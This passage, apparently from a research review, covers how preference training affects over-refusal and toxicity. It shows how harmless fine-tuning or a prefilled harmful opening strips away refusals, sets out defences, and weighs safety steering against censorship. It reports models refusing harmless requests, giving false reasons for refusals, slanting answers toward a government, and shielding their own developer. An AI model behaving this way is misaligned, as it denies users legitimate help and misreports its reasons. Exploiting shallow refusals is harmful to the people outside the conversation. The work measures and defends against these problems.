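A fixed opening probably encourages the model to decide how to respond in its first few words, based on whatever stands out in the prompt. In another experiment, Kim and Kim added the stock statement only to refusals of prompts containing a particular word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions containing it, down from 88%, while the rate for most other groups of questions barely changed. For "kill", the rate fell less, from 82% to 76%.

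These models learned by imitation, without preference training. But RLHF and DPO usually start from such a model and penalize large departures from it, so they may preserve the habit.

### Is preference training to blame?

The objection that over-refusal is built into RLHF and DPO has some truth, since Cherednichenko and Klypa's method led to far fewer refusals of harmless requests than DPO did.

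Preference training makes a model refuse too much when the data reward refusals and contain too few harmless requests that look harmful. It can also make a model too willing to comply with harmful requests, as it did in InstructGPT, whose labelers had put helpfulness first.

Better data can correct this. The *FalseReject* team fine-tuned a base version of Llama 3 8B on 12,000 general examples, with and without an additional 1,300 of its own. The responses in the added examples acknowledged that a request could be read in a safe or an unsafe way, then helped with the safe one. Adding these examples raised the share of harmless prompts that got a useful answer from 57.4% to 98.8% on the team's own test, and from 44.6% to 64.7% on OR-Bench, a test from another team. The OR-Bench result is a better guide to how well the training carries over to unfamiliar prompts. Scores on four tests of harmful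 requests stayed the same or improved slightly.

Some refusals come from content filters in the service around the model, not from the model's training. In RefusalBench, 99.8% of refusals from Anthropic's models had the same broad reason, safety policy. On the 15 openly harmful prompts, every refusal came from a content filter. Weidener and colleagues therefore treat the results as measuring the whole service, including any filters, rather than the model alone. If a filter blocks a harmless question about enzymes, retraining the model on better preference pairs won't get it answered.

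## Whether the effect survives later training

Companies and hobbyists often download an open chat model and train it further, such as on customer-service transcripts or mathematics problems. Preference training mostly doesn't remove a model's ability to write abuse, so later training could bring the abuse back even if the new data contain none. In most experiments the abuse did return, but how much varied widely with the model, the task and the training settings.

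### Toxicity after harmless fine-tuning

Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, trained six small chat models on Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Each model then continued 2,400 prompts, most of them from Gehman and colleagues' collection. The table shows the share of continuations that a hate-speech classifier judged toxic:

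| Model | Base version | Chat version | Chat version after Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Phi-3 mini | not public | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | not public | 3.9% | 6.4% |

Fine-tuning on the Dolly dataset for one epoch undid most of the developers' toxicity reduction in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1, and it left Gemma 2B more toxic than its base version. Llama 2 hardly changed, perhaps because its chat training had reduced toxicity the least.

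Refusal rates and toxicity can also change separately. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) scored only answers that were not refusals, and found that training Mistral on Dolly raised their average and maximum toxicity. Answers that fulfilled a bad request ranged from harmless to highly toxic.

### Refusals after a hundred examples

Refusals can disappear much faster. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned two chat models on harmless instructions from a dataset called Alpaca and then gave them harmful requests. These are the shares of harmful answers:

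| Model and method | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

The Llama result partly reflects training that damaged the model's general abilities. Training all the weights lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, from 69% to 55% after 100 examples and to 28% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Few developers would release such a model. Qwen is better evidence that safety is unusually fragile, because its MMLU score fell only from 74% to 70% after 100 examples.

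More safety training beforehand did not make the effect survive later training. Training on about 10,000 refusals cut the rate of harmful answers to 0% in both models, but further training on just 100 harmless examples raised it to 60% for Llama and 68% for Qwen.

The damage to safety also depends on the new task. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that harmful answers from Llama 2 7B Chat rose from 1.5% to 23.4% after training on dialogue summaries, but only to 3.3% after training on school mathematics. A Gemma model's rate of harmful answers stayed below 3% on every task they tried. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that how similar new data is to harmful data does not predict the damage. Guo and colleagues tried selecting the harmless examples that conflicted least with safety training, but at least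 half of Llama's answers were still harmful.

### When chat models learn to reason

Many developers now train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compares ten reasoning models with five instruction-tuned ones. Developers had trained the reasoning models using supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, reinforcement learning with GRPO or similar methods, or distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger one.

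The models continued 1,200 toxic prompts under three kinds of system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's request. One was neutral, one encouraged toxic language, and one forbade it. The Perspective API scored the final answers but not the reasoning that led to them.

With neutral system prompts, the average toxicity score was 0.177 for the instruction-tuned models, 0.419 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.314 after reinforcement learning and 0.203 after distillation. These averages mix different starting points, because not every training method has a reasoning model to match each of the five instruction-tuned ones. The paper also reports results for individual models, and averaging only the matched pairs gives:

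| Training method | Neutral | Toxicity forbidden | Toxicity encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.240 → 0.419 | 0.187 → 0.409 | 0.475 → 0.492 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.097 → 0.314 | 0.068 → 0.209 | 0.227 → 0.449 |
| Distillation | 0.200 → 0.203 | 0.156 → 0.138 | 0.377 → 0.451 |

In this comparison, reinforcement learning has the largest increase under neutral prompts. The average for distillation combines changes in opposite directions. One distilled Qwen model scored lower than its instruction-tuned counterpart (0.157 against 0.326), while a distilled Llama model scored higher than its counterpart (0.197 against 0.081).

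Only the supervised fine-tuning results clearly test whether safety training survives, because only those models started from the instruction-tuned versions in the comparison. DeepSeek built its distilled models from base versions of Qwen and Llama, which had no chat safety training to lose. DeepScaleR, one of the reinforcement learning models, started from a distilled DeepSeek model that scored 0.233 under neutral prompts. DeepScaleR scored 0.236, so reinforcement learning seems to have added almost nothing to the score.

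The supervised models also became less responsive to instructions about toxicity. The smallest scored between 0.40 and 0.44 under all three kinds of system prompt. When told to be toxic, the 7-billion-parameter model was less toxic than its instruction-tuned counterpart (0.472 versus 0.574). On average, the supervised models refused 83% of simple moral questions, compared with under 1% for the instruction-tuned models, so the training evidently affected much more than their avoidance of abuse. None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest commercial reasoning models, whose developers often add further safety training.

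### Why the first few words matter

Qi and colleagues suggest that refusals are fragile because safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the team started the base model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Training can therefore make a model look safe by changing only how its answers begin.

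The chat and base models' next-token probabilities differed strongly over the first few tokens of harmful answers and much less afterwards.

An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a toxic answer has four words. The table gives the probability of each word, assuming that the model has already written the ones before it:

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | Whole answer | Whole answer if word 1 returns to 50% |
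|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 50% | 80% | 90% | 90% | 32% | 32% |
| Only the opening changes | 0.5% | 80% | 90% | 90% | 0.32% | 32% |
| The whole answer changes | 5% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0.32% | 3.2% |

Both kinds of safety training make the answer about 100 times rarer. DPO's loss would score them equally on avoiding it, because the loss depends only on the probability of the whole answer. But if later training makes the first word common again, the model in the second row becomes as toxic as it was before safety training.

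Once the first toxic word is there, the model in the second row completes the answer 65% of the time, compared with 6.4% for the model in the third row. Language models learn to continue text consistently, which usually makes them coherent but also means that a toxic opening tends to lead to a toxic answer. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2 7B Chat continued harmfully 42% of the time.

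Ordinary training data do little to correct this. People who write example refusals rarely begin with harmful text and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful continuation, so the reward model has nothing to penalize.

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) add a mathematical reason why training may mainly change the opening of a refusal. After "I'm sorry, but I", even a base model can predict the rest fairly well. Supervised fine-tuning pushes up the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the token's current probability. An opening word at 2% gets a push of 0.98, while a later word at 90% gets only 0.10. They prove that if the later tokens are nearly certain, both supervised fine-tuning and DPO concentrate on the opening at the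 start of training. In the Llama models they measured, the later tokens had probabilities of only around 0.5, so the real effect is probably weaker than in the proof.

Refusals are easy to restore after fine-tuning, as expected if fine-tuning mainly disturbs the opening of an answer. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, 10 safety examples brought the rate of harmful answers back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Starting each answer with a refusal phrase, without any retraining, cut one Llama model's rate of harmful answers from 59.6% to 2.1%.

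The team also copied the original model's final-layer state into the fine-tuned model, which restored 97% of its preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model computes its next-token scores directly from that state.

### Recovering in mid-answer

Most of this evidence concerns refusals, but a toxic remark can also appear halfway through a long, otherwise useful answer, where a safe opening gives little protection. The model may still be able to detect the problem. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that harm becomes easier to detect in a model's internal state as a bad answer continues, especially if software inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn.

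Qi and colleagues used 256 harmful requests to train Llama 2 7B Chat to refuse even after it had begun a harmful answer. In half of the training cases, the answer began with up to 100 tokens of harmful text and then switched abruptly to a refusal. After this training, the model continued a five-token harmful opening 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%, and a 40-token one 4.5% of the time, down from 57.0%. It also lost less of its safety than the original model did in later training on harmless data. Its win rate on a general test of answer quality fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

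Refusing is a clumsy way to correct one offensive sentence in a page of good advice. In *BSAFE*, Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) instead taught models to backtrack. After writing something toxic, the model produces a special "backtrack" token, repeats the offending passage, produces a "replace" token, writes a better version and continues the answer. In one training example, a description of a good leader includes "He is smart and confident", and the correction changes "He is" to "They are".

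The team used a larger Gemma model to write 128,000 training examples. They tested backtracking on answers that had already begun to turn harmful, and compared it with resetting, which discards the whole answer and starts again. Gemma 2 9B's continuations were harmful in 52% of cases with its usual training, 45% with resetting and 9% with backtracking. The model's scores on two mathematics tests did not fall.

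The team built this test much like the training data, which probably favors backtracking. But the rate also fell from 61.0% to 5.7% on harmful answers from another team's benchmark. With backtracking, the user may see the insult before the correction if an application displays text as the model writes it.

### Making safety training last

Another approach is to protect the opening of a response during later training. Qi and colleagues added a penalty that made the probabilities of the first five tokens hard to change. After training on dialogue summaries, Llama 2 gave harmful answers 3.2% of the time with the penalty and 23.4% without it, and its summaries were nearly as good. Training on mathematics had done little harm to safety even without the penalty, and adding it noticeably lowered accuracy, from 41.7% to 37.4%.

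Sel and colleagues extended this protection to any point where the original model would be likely to backtrack. In a severe test, they trained the model on harmful examples and then gave it the beginnings of harmful answers. It continued 7.7% of them harmfully, compared with 80.3% when only the opening was protected. On their own smaller benchmark, the rates were 12% and 28%.

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, ran DPO in three stages, from easy preference pairs to hard ones, and updated the reference model after each stage. Compared with standard DPO, this reduced harmful answers to unfamiliar kinds of request by 13.6 percentage points and extended the effect of training beyond the first few tokens of the answer. They did not test whether these improvements last through further training.

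A more drastic option is to remove some of a model's ability to cause harm. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), researchers deleted weights involved in harmful answers before fine-tuning models on Dolly. After fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B had a harmfulness score of 0.036, compared with 0.300 without the deletion. The benefit was much smaller for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 0.153 with the deletion and 0.224 without it.

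In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) tried to make safety depend on more of the network. Earlier studies had found that refusals rely heavily on a few thousand neurons. Their method gradually switches off the most important safety neurons while preference training teaches the rest of the network to refuse. Avoiding toxic wording may depend less on a small set of neurons, since Yang and colleagues found that DPO spread that change over more than half of a model's neurons.

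They tested the method on four models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. The modified models still mostly refused harmful requests with three times as many neurons switched off as it took to disable refusals in the originals, and they largely kept their general abilities. The method may also help against benign fine-tuning, but these results are only indirect evidence, because such fine-tuning shifts many weights slightly instead of switching off selected neurons. The researchers explicitly leave hostile fine-tuning out of scope.

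### Adapting a released model

A developer who adapts a model can't rely on its published safety scores, because they describe the model before adaptation. Checking the new data for toxic text isn't enough, since ordinary instruction datasets such as Dolly and Alpaca can also make a model less safe. Kini and colleagues recommend testing the model both before and after adaptation. The tests should measure toxicity as well as refusals and include long answers, where problems may appear after a polite opening.

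LoRA is a sensible default for fine-tuning on small datasets, but it gives less protection as the dataset grows. In Guo and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 stayed safe after LoRA fine-tuning on 100 examples, but not after 5,000. Hawkins and colleagues saw toxicity rise when they used LoRA with Dolly's 15,000 examples.

Adding a few dozen safety examples at the end takes little work and worked well on the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models that Guo and colleagues tested. The developer should then check how the model responds to harmless requests that sound dangerous, because a model can also reach 0% harmful answers by refusing too much. These precautions protect against accidental damage to a model's safety training, but someone with access to the model's weights can still remove it on purpose.

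## Whether steering for safety differs from censorship

RLHF and DPO can suppress any kind of content, harmful or not. RLHF learns from a score and DPO from a label, and neither includes the reason an answer was rated well or badly. In the earlier example with three possible answers, a reward of −2 cut the toxic answer's probability from 20% to 2%. The same reward would have cut it by the same amount if that answer had been an accurate account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, or a fair criticism of the company that built the model. Any difference between safety training and censorship must come from the reasons for suppressing an answer and from who benefits.

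### The case for calling it censorship

In *AI Alignment Is Censorship*, Wang and Göksel define censorship as any intentional suppression of content from an information system by a state or corporation. This definition covers both training a chatbot not to write insults and training it not to discuss Taiwan's independence. They accept that censorship "isn't always inherently objectionable", but they object to the word "alignment" because it makes every restriction sound good and draws attention away from the companies and governments that control the models.

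One of their examples has little to do with preventing abuse or crime. In the months before the 2024 US presidential election, OpenAI added an instruction to ChatGPT's system prompt to refuse general questions about voting procedures, such as registration and mail-in ballots. OpenAI may have wanted to avoid giving voters wrong information, but the instruction still blocked lawful, useful answers.

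Wang and Göksel expect chatbots to restrict more content than social media does. Section 230, a US law, mostly shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Developers argue that their models create content instead of hosting it, which may help them in copyright disputes but could make them liable for what the models write. They usually lose less money by refusing a borderline request than by risking a lawsuit. New models also learn partly from text that older models wrote, so they can inherit the older models' restrictions.

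Censorship would be easier to identify if there were a neutral model for comparison. The base model isn't neutral because, as Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, its training text already reflects particular norms and omissions. RLHF then changes the same weights that store the model's knowledge, so it can't be removed like a filter to reveal a neutral model underneath.

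### Harm to others and protection of the powerful

A common reply is that moderation and censorship serve different people. Astral Codex Ten's *Moderation Is Different From Censorship*, an essay about social media, describes moderation as the ordinary business of giving customers a product they like, and censorship as ensuring that people in power approve of the information, whatever customers want. Under this definition, a third party who stops a message between a willing sender and a willing recipient is censoring it.

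This distinction works well for unprompted abuse, since someone who asks for a recipe doesn't want to be insulted, but not for help with crime. A user who asks how to forge a doctor's signature wants the answer, so under it a refusal would count as censorship. The reason to refuse is instead that the answer could harm someone outside the conversation. In the Berkman Klein Center's *The Word Censorship Has An Actual Meaning* (2024), Dylan Moses also argues that moderation isn't always censorship, because "not all speech is equal".

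Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, offer a more precise test. They accept that many cases are ambiguous, but they call the use of alignment methods misuse if it meets either of two criteria:

- It violates internationally recognized human rights, including freedom of expression and access to information.
- It serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see the decision nor challenge it.

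Refusing to explain how to forge a signature meets neither criterion. Refusing to say what happened in Tiananmen Square meets the first, and training a model to hide its developer's failings would meet the second. Wang and Göksel's definition counts all three as censorship, but they don't object to every act of censorship, so they could still agree about which of the three are acceptable. Much of the dispute is therefore about how to define "censorship".

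The more serious disagreement is about whether to trust developers' stated reasons for suppressing answers. A government can describe criticism as a threat to national security, and a company can describe bad publicity as misinformation. Preventing harm to others is a good reason to suppress an answer, but a developer's claim to be doing so is only weak evidence that this is its real reason.

### Two hard cases

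Germany punishes Holocaust denial, while US law generally protects it. If a chatbot refuses a user's request for a leaflet denying the Holocaust, the refusal protects a minority from hatred and doesn't serve a powerful few, so it doesn't meet the second criterion for misuse. The first criterion is harder to apply, because freedom of expression is also a human right and societies disagree about its limits. Ball and Hackemann admit that anyone's judgment of such cases, including a scientist's, will depend partly on their background.

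Preventing harm is at least a reason to treat this request differently from a student's question about what Holocaust deniers claim and why they are wrong. Answering the student helps counter the hatred, so refusing would be much harder to defend. A model that avoids the whole subject would not help the student in either country.

National laws differ, but every user of a model normally gets the same weights. Ball and Hackemann warn that a developer may apply the strictest country's rules everywhere to avoid the cost of training regional versions. A filter outside the model could follow local law more closely.

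Medical information raises a similar problem when a treatment is legal in one place but not in another. Wang and Göksel imagine someone in the United States asking ChatGPT for urgent help with abortion care and being told that the request is illegal. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5's rate of refusing to repeat Wikipedia pages about abortion rose from 0% to 20% in early September 2025. That same week, Texas legislators passed a bill letting private individuals sue distributors of abortion medication.

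The 20% came from only two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". The reason given in GPT-5's refusals was dangerous procedural details and dosages. That reason is plausible for "Medical abortion", since a wrong dose can cause harm, although anyone can read the same text on Wikipedia.

GPT-4.1's refusals on abortion rose to 30% about a week later. The researchers then gave it individual pages 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated page, "Skilled worker". It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, though it had not refused that page before. Concern about dosages is unlikely to explain its refusal of a page about political campaigners.

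The team concluded that refusals had probably increased but could not determine why, and OpenAI had announced no change. Medical caution, fear of lawsuits or a side effect of an unrelated update could each produce the same refusals. Only medical caution is a concern about harm, so we cannot tell from a refusal alone whether it was censorship.

### Where a developer can suppress an answer

A developer can intervene before, during or after preference training. Ball and Hackemann compare how much each method demands of someone who wants to misuse it:

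| | Filtering the original training data | Preference training | Run-time controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The original training process | Model weights | The running service |
| Computing power | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of changing | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of the effect | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

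Filtering has the deepest effect because a model can't repeat a fact that was filtered out unless later training or a prompt supplies it. Filtering can also affect other developers' models. Studies cited by Ball and Hackemann found that Western models censor some answers in Simplified Chinese, apparently because the Chinese government has shaped so much of the text available in it.

A developer using preference training can choose sympathetic labelers and tell them which views to prefer. Methods that use written principles make this easier, since the developer can edit the principles and generate new labels without hiring anyone. The result is shallower than that of filtering, and further training can gradually undo it, as it can with safety training.

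Run-time controls include system prompts and filters that check answers. *Financial Times* journalists saw the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of President Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because a filter had caught it. According to Lin, DeepSeek-R1 combines censorship in its weights with filters around the official app. A politically motivated refusal therefore isn't necessarily a product of RLHF or DPO, and with a closed model, outsiders usually can't tell whether training or a run-time control produced it.

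### When a government specifies the refusals

China is the clearest case of a state using training data for political control. Its 2023 rules for generative AI require output to align with "socialist core values" and ban content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. The country's internet regulator also reportedly requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. They must also prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether the models' answers are "safe". These figures come from a 2024 account that Ball and Hackemann cite, and current practice may differ.

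The other half of the refusal prompts presumably includes some requests that developers elsewhere would also refuse. If a developer uses the whole set for DPO, the same loss function applies to a request for a bomb recipe and a question about the party's record. The trained model could then score well on an ordinary safety test and still censor political facts.

A national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect in November 2025. It largely repeats a technical document from February 2024 but has higher status, according to ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, which also warns that practice can differ from the text. According to a summary by Tech Jacks Solutions, a secondary source, the standard requires at least 500 questions that a model must refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. In samples of 300,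 the model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second.

If the summary is right, the Chinese standard penalizes over-refusal much as the safety tests described earlier do. A limit on refusals might also encourage developers to train models to give approved answers on sensitive subjects instead of refusing.

Ball and Hackemann report that the Trump administration has also pushed companies to change their models, for example by removing instructions about diversity, equity and inclusion. A July 2025 policy limits federal contracts to models that are "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral". A company can refuse these terms and lose the business, whereas a developer in China can't lawfully offer a public chatbot without following the content rules. The American pressure is therefore weaker, but it could still affect training if the contracts are valuable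 enough.

The US Constitution would probably prevent the government from ordering developers to censor their models. It may also protect a private owner who chooses to slant a model's output.

### Measuring political refusals

A model that refuses a request because the request is harmful should answer once the harmful part is removed. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test based on this idea, with 3,600 politically sensitive prompts. Half are based on tweets that Twitter had removed or withheld in five countries, and the other half adapt questions that are sensitive in China to several other countries.

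GPT-4o then extracted the topics of each prompt and put them into a neutral question, "Can you answer questions about …?" The team counted a full refusal of the neutral question as censorship:

| Model | Refused the original prompt | Refused the neutral question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 0.9% |
| OLMo 7B | 21.0% | 2.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 7.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.5% | 7.0% |
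| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 70B) | 25.8% | 11.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1% | 26.7% |

The last figure is misleading because it excludes the 87% of neutral questions to which Llama 3.1 8B gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies. The model refused only 3.5% of all the neutral questions. DeepSeek's result is more meaningful because its refusal rate on neutral questions was nearly half its rate on the originals.

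Even so, "censorship" may overstate what this test measures. A model might refuse a neutral question because clumsy safety training taught it to avoid certain words, as in ordinary over-refusal. The test shows that the subject alone can trigger a refusal, but not that anyone intended to suppress the subject.

Dai and colleagues used milder material, collecting 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues. About every two weeks during the summer of 2025, they asked models to repeat each page. GPT-5 refused to repeat 1.2% of the pages, GPT-4.1 3.9%, and DeepSeek 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese.

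The differences were much larger on 20 topics that earlier research had found heavily censored on the Chinese web. DeepSeek refused about 31% of those pages, compared with 4.9% for GPT-4.1 and 0.4% for GPT-5. This is strong evidence of political restriction, because the pages were encyclopedic and the two companies' models differed so much on the subjects that Chinese law restricts.

OpenAI's models also changed in ways the company had not announced. In the second half of August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not. Each topic had roughly ten pages at most, so the rise may amount to only about four pages. News coverage of the war in Gaza had increased at the time, but this does not prove that the cause was political.

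A request to repeat a long page is also unusual. A refusal rate overstates how much a model withholds when it declines but offers a summary. But the rate misses cases in which a model replaces the text without saying so. When asked to repeat a passage about Taiwan, DeepSeek instead wrote that Taiwan was an "inalienable part of China", which the team did not count as a refusal.

### Slanted answers instead of refusals

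The Taiwan answer may be part of a wider change. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, tested nine open models on subjects that are sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party. Frank matched each question with a similarly structured one about a Western subject, for example pairing Tiananmen Square with the 1970 shootings at Kent State University in Ohio. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (party talking points that deny established facts).

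These are the results for Alibaba's Qwen models on 16 sensitive prompts in Chinese:

| Model | Released | Refused | Average slant of the other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

Refusals rose and then fell to zero, while the slant increased with each generation. The models scored close to 1 on the Western counterparts. A test that counted only refusals would rank the newest models as the least censored, even though their answers followed the party line most closely.

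The trend is uncertain because it rests on 16 prompts and one AI judge. In a related task, Gemini classified 43 answers as evasive in a way that favored the party, and a human rater agreed on only 14. Frank did not check the perfect scores of 5.00 against human ratings. Two of Qwen3.5-9B's answers were short stock replies that could pass for refusals.

There is better evidence that slanted answers exist. People reviewed 128 answers in Chinese from four models and labeled 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's as propaganda, along with 78% of those from a small DeepSeek-R1 model. A second reviewer largely agreed on which answers were propaganda. GLM-4-9B, from the Chinese company Zhipu, gave accurate answers 88% of the time and no propaganda, so a model's country of origin doesn't determine how it answers.

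Larger models may behave differently from the small ones in the table. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which compares answers to paired prompts about international conflicts, found that Qwen3.5 fully refused 22.2% of prompts at 122 billion parameters and 10.6% at 397 billion. The 122-billion-parameter model refused one version but not the other in 18% of pairs. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B did so in only 3.8% of pairs, although its refusal rate was almost as high, at 21.1%. Unequal treatment is better evidence of political bias than a high refusal rate, which may reflect general caution. *Poli-Bias* also compares pairs in which the model answered both prompts, which can reveal slant that refusal counts miss.

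In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models and similarly found that the overall gap in refusal rates between countries depended heavily on which models they included. They got clearer results by changing details within a prompt, such as the political target or whether the text could help people organize. Models sometimes refused criticism that was unlikely to help people organize, even though they could distinguish it from a call to do so.

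Frank also looked for a difference inside five models. In each, one direction separated politically sensitive prompts from ordinary ones, and another separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. The two directions were nearly at right angles in four of the models. In GLM-4-9B, they were closely aligned in early layers for one set of political prompts, but much less so for another. These models therefore mostly represent political sensitivity and harm separately, and preference training can teach them to refuse either kind of prompt.

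### Refusals that protect the developer

There is much less evidence that developers train models to protect the developers. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (Lee, 2025) describes a commercial chatbot that analyzed other companies freely but declined to judge its own provider, giving its lack of access to internal documents as the reason. When questioned, it replied that this was inconsistent.

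This evidence is weak because it comes from a single 86-turn conversation with one unnamed model, and the full transcript is not public. The user deliberately pressed the model about contradictions, and chatbots often agree with persistent users. A model's explanation of its own training is also unreliable. Lee makes no claim about the cause and notes that legal caution or a side effect of training could explain the pattern. A better test would give several models the same allegations and documents many times, changing only the name of the accused company.

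Grok's case is better documented, though it concerns the owner's opinions more than the company's reputation. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with, and the model's tone soon changed. Grok has also promoted claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. Ball and Hackemann treat this as manipulation in an owner's interest, which would meet their second criterion. But the changes apparently came from the system prompt, so the case shows what an owner might want from a model but is not evidence that anyone used RLHF or DPO to get it.

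### What outsiders can check

Ball and Hackemann do not want alignment research to stop, because criminals would find unprotected models useful. They consider the libertarian objection that adults should decide what they read, and that nobody expects Microsoft to inspect every Word document for extremist pamphlets. They also consider the view that the danger of censorship is exaggerated, since governments can simply ban models and courts in democracies can protect free speech. They reply to this second objection that such protection depends on a strong rule of law, which many countries lack.

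Proposed remedies include giving independent auditors access to training data and content policies, keeping a variety of competing models available, teaching users to recognize manipulation, and having researchers discuss the possible misuse of their own methods more seriously. These remedies would help most when the developer is responsible for the censorship. If a government ordered it, giving that government the training data would accomplish little, and competition can't help users who have no access to foreign models. Tests that work without the developer's cooperation are more useful in that case, because researchers in other countries can run them.

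Comparing a model's behavior with its developer's published content policy is a good first step in telling safety steering from censorship. If the model consistently avoids a subject the policy doesn't mention, the developer should have to explain why. But publishing a rule doesn't make it legitimate. China's public ban on harming the nation's image, for example, restricts political speech.

The reasons models give for refusing also need checking. In the study by Dai and colleagues, about 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text. It gave this reason for a page about the persecution of Uyghurs in China, yet in more than 380 cases it repeated a longer article. Some refusals cited copyright, although Wikipedia's license allows copying. Models learn to produce such explanations, which may not describe what caused the refusal.

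Changing one feature of a request at a time gives better evidence:

| Change to the request | Expected if the concern is harm | Expected if the aim is political protection |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the subject but remove the harmful part | The model answers | The model still refuses or gives a slanted answer |
| Replace the government or company being criticized | The answer is equally critical | The answer is milder for the protected one |
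| Make a neutral question more hostile | Refusals become more common | The neutral question already gets a refusal |

The last row reflects a contrast Frank found between models. Some Chinese models refused to say what happened in Tiananmen Square however politely they were asked, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini refused only provocative versions of the question, such as those calling Xi a dictator. None of these tests is conclusive, since a model with poor safety training can also refuse a harmless question. But a model that fails all three in ways that favor the same government is much less likely to be doing so by accident.

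Such tests need enough prompts and should cover more than one language. In an early screen with eight prompts, Moonshot's Kimi K2 appeared to censor questions about China 88 percentage points more often than matching questions about the West. With 32 prompts, the gap fell to 9 points. Most models that answered factually in English refused some of the same questions in Chinese or gave slanted answers.

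A university could afford regular monitoring, but the cost is not trivial. Dai and colleagues estimated that running their test on DeepSeek and two OpenAI models every week would cost about $11,000 to $14,000 a year. Repeating each request often enough to separate real changes from chance could cost a hundred times as much.

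## Limits on who may use a model and for what

A use restriction withholds harmless answers because of who is asking, what the answer is for, or how much the person has already used the model, whereas safety training withholds harmful answers from everyone. For example, a school that blocks chatbots on its laptops also blocks accurate explanations of photosynthesis. Preference training does much less to enforce use restrictions than to reduce abusive output, because a grader can usually recognize a toxic answer from its text but often can't tell from the text that the user or purpose is forbidden.

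### How researchers draw the line

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) distinguishes acceptable use policies, which bind the user, from model behavior policies, which govern the model. A developer can enforce part of an acceptable use policy by using RLHF to train the model to refuse requests that would violate it. But the two kinds of policy don't match exactly, since many developers train their models to be polite without forbidding users to generate rude text.

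Acceptable use policies contain two kinds of rules. Some ban content, such as harassment, while others restrict what Klyman calls "types of end use". AI21 Labs, for example, did not let customers automatically post its model's text on any public site where more than 100 people might see it. This rule covered even harmless text, such as a weather report.

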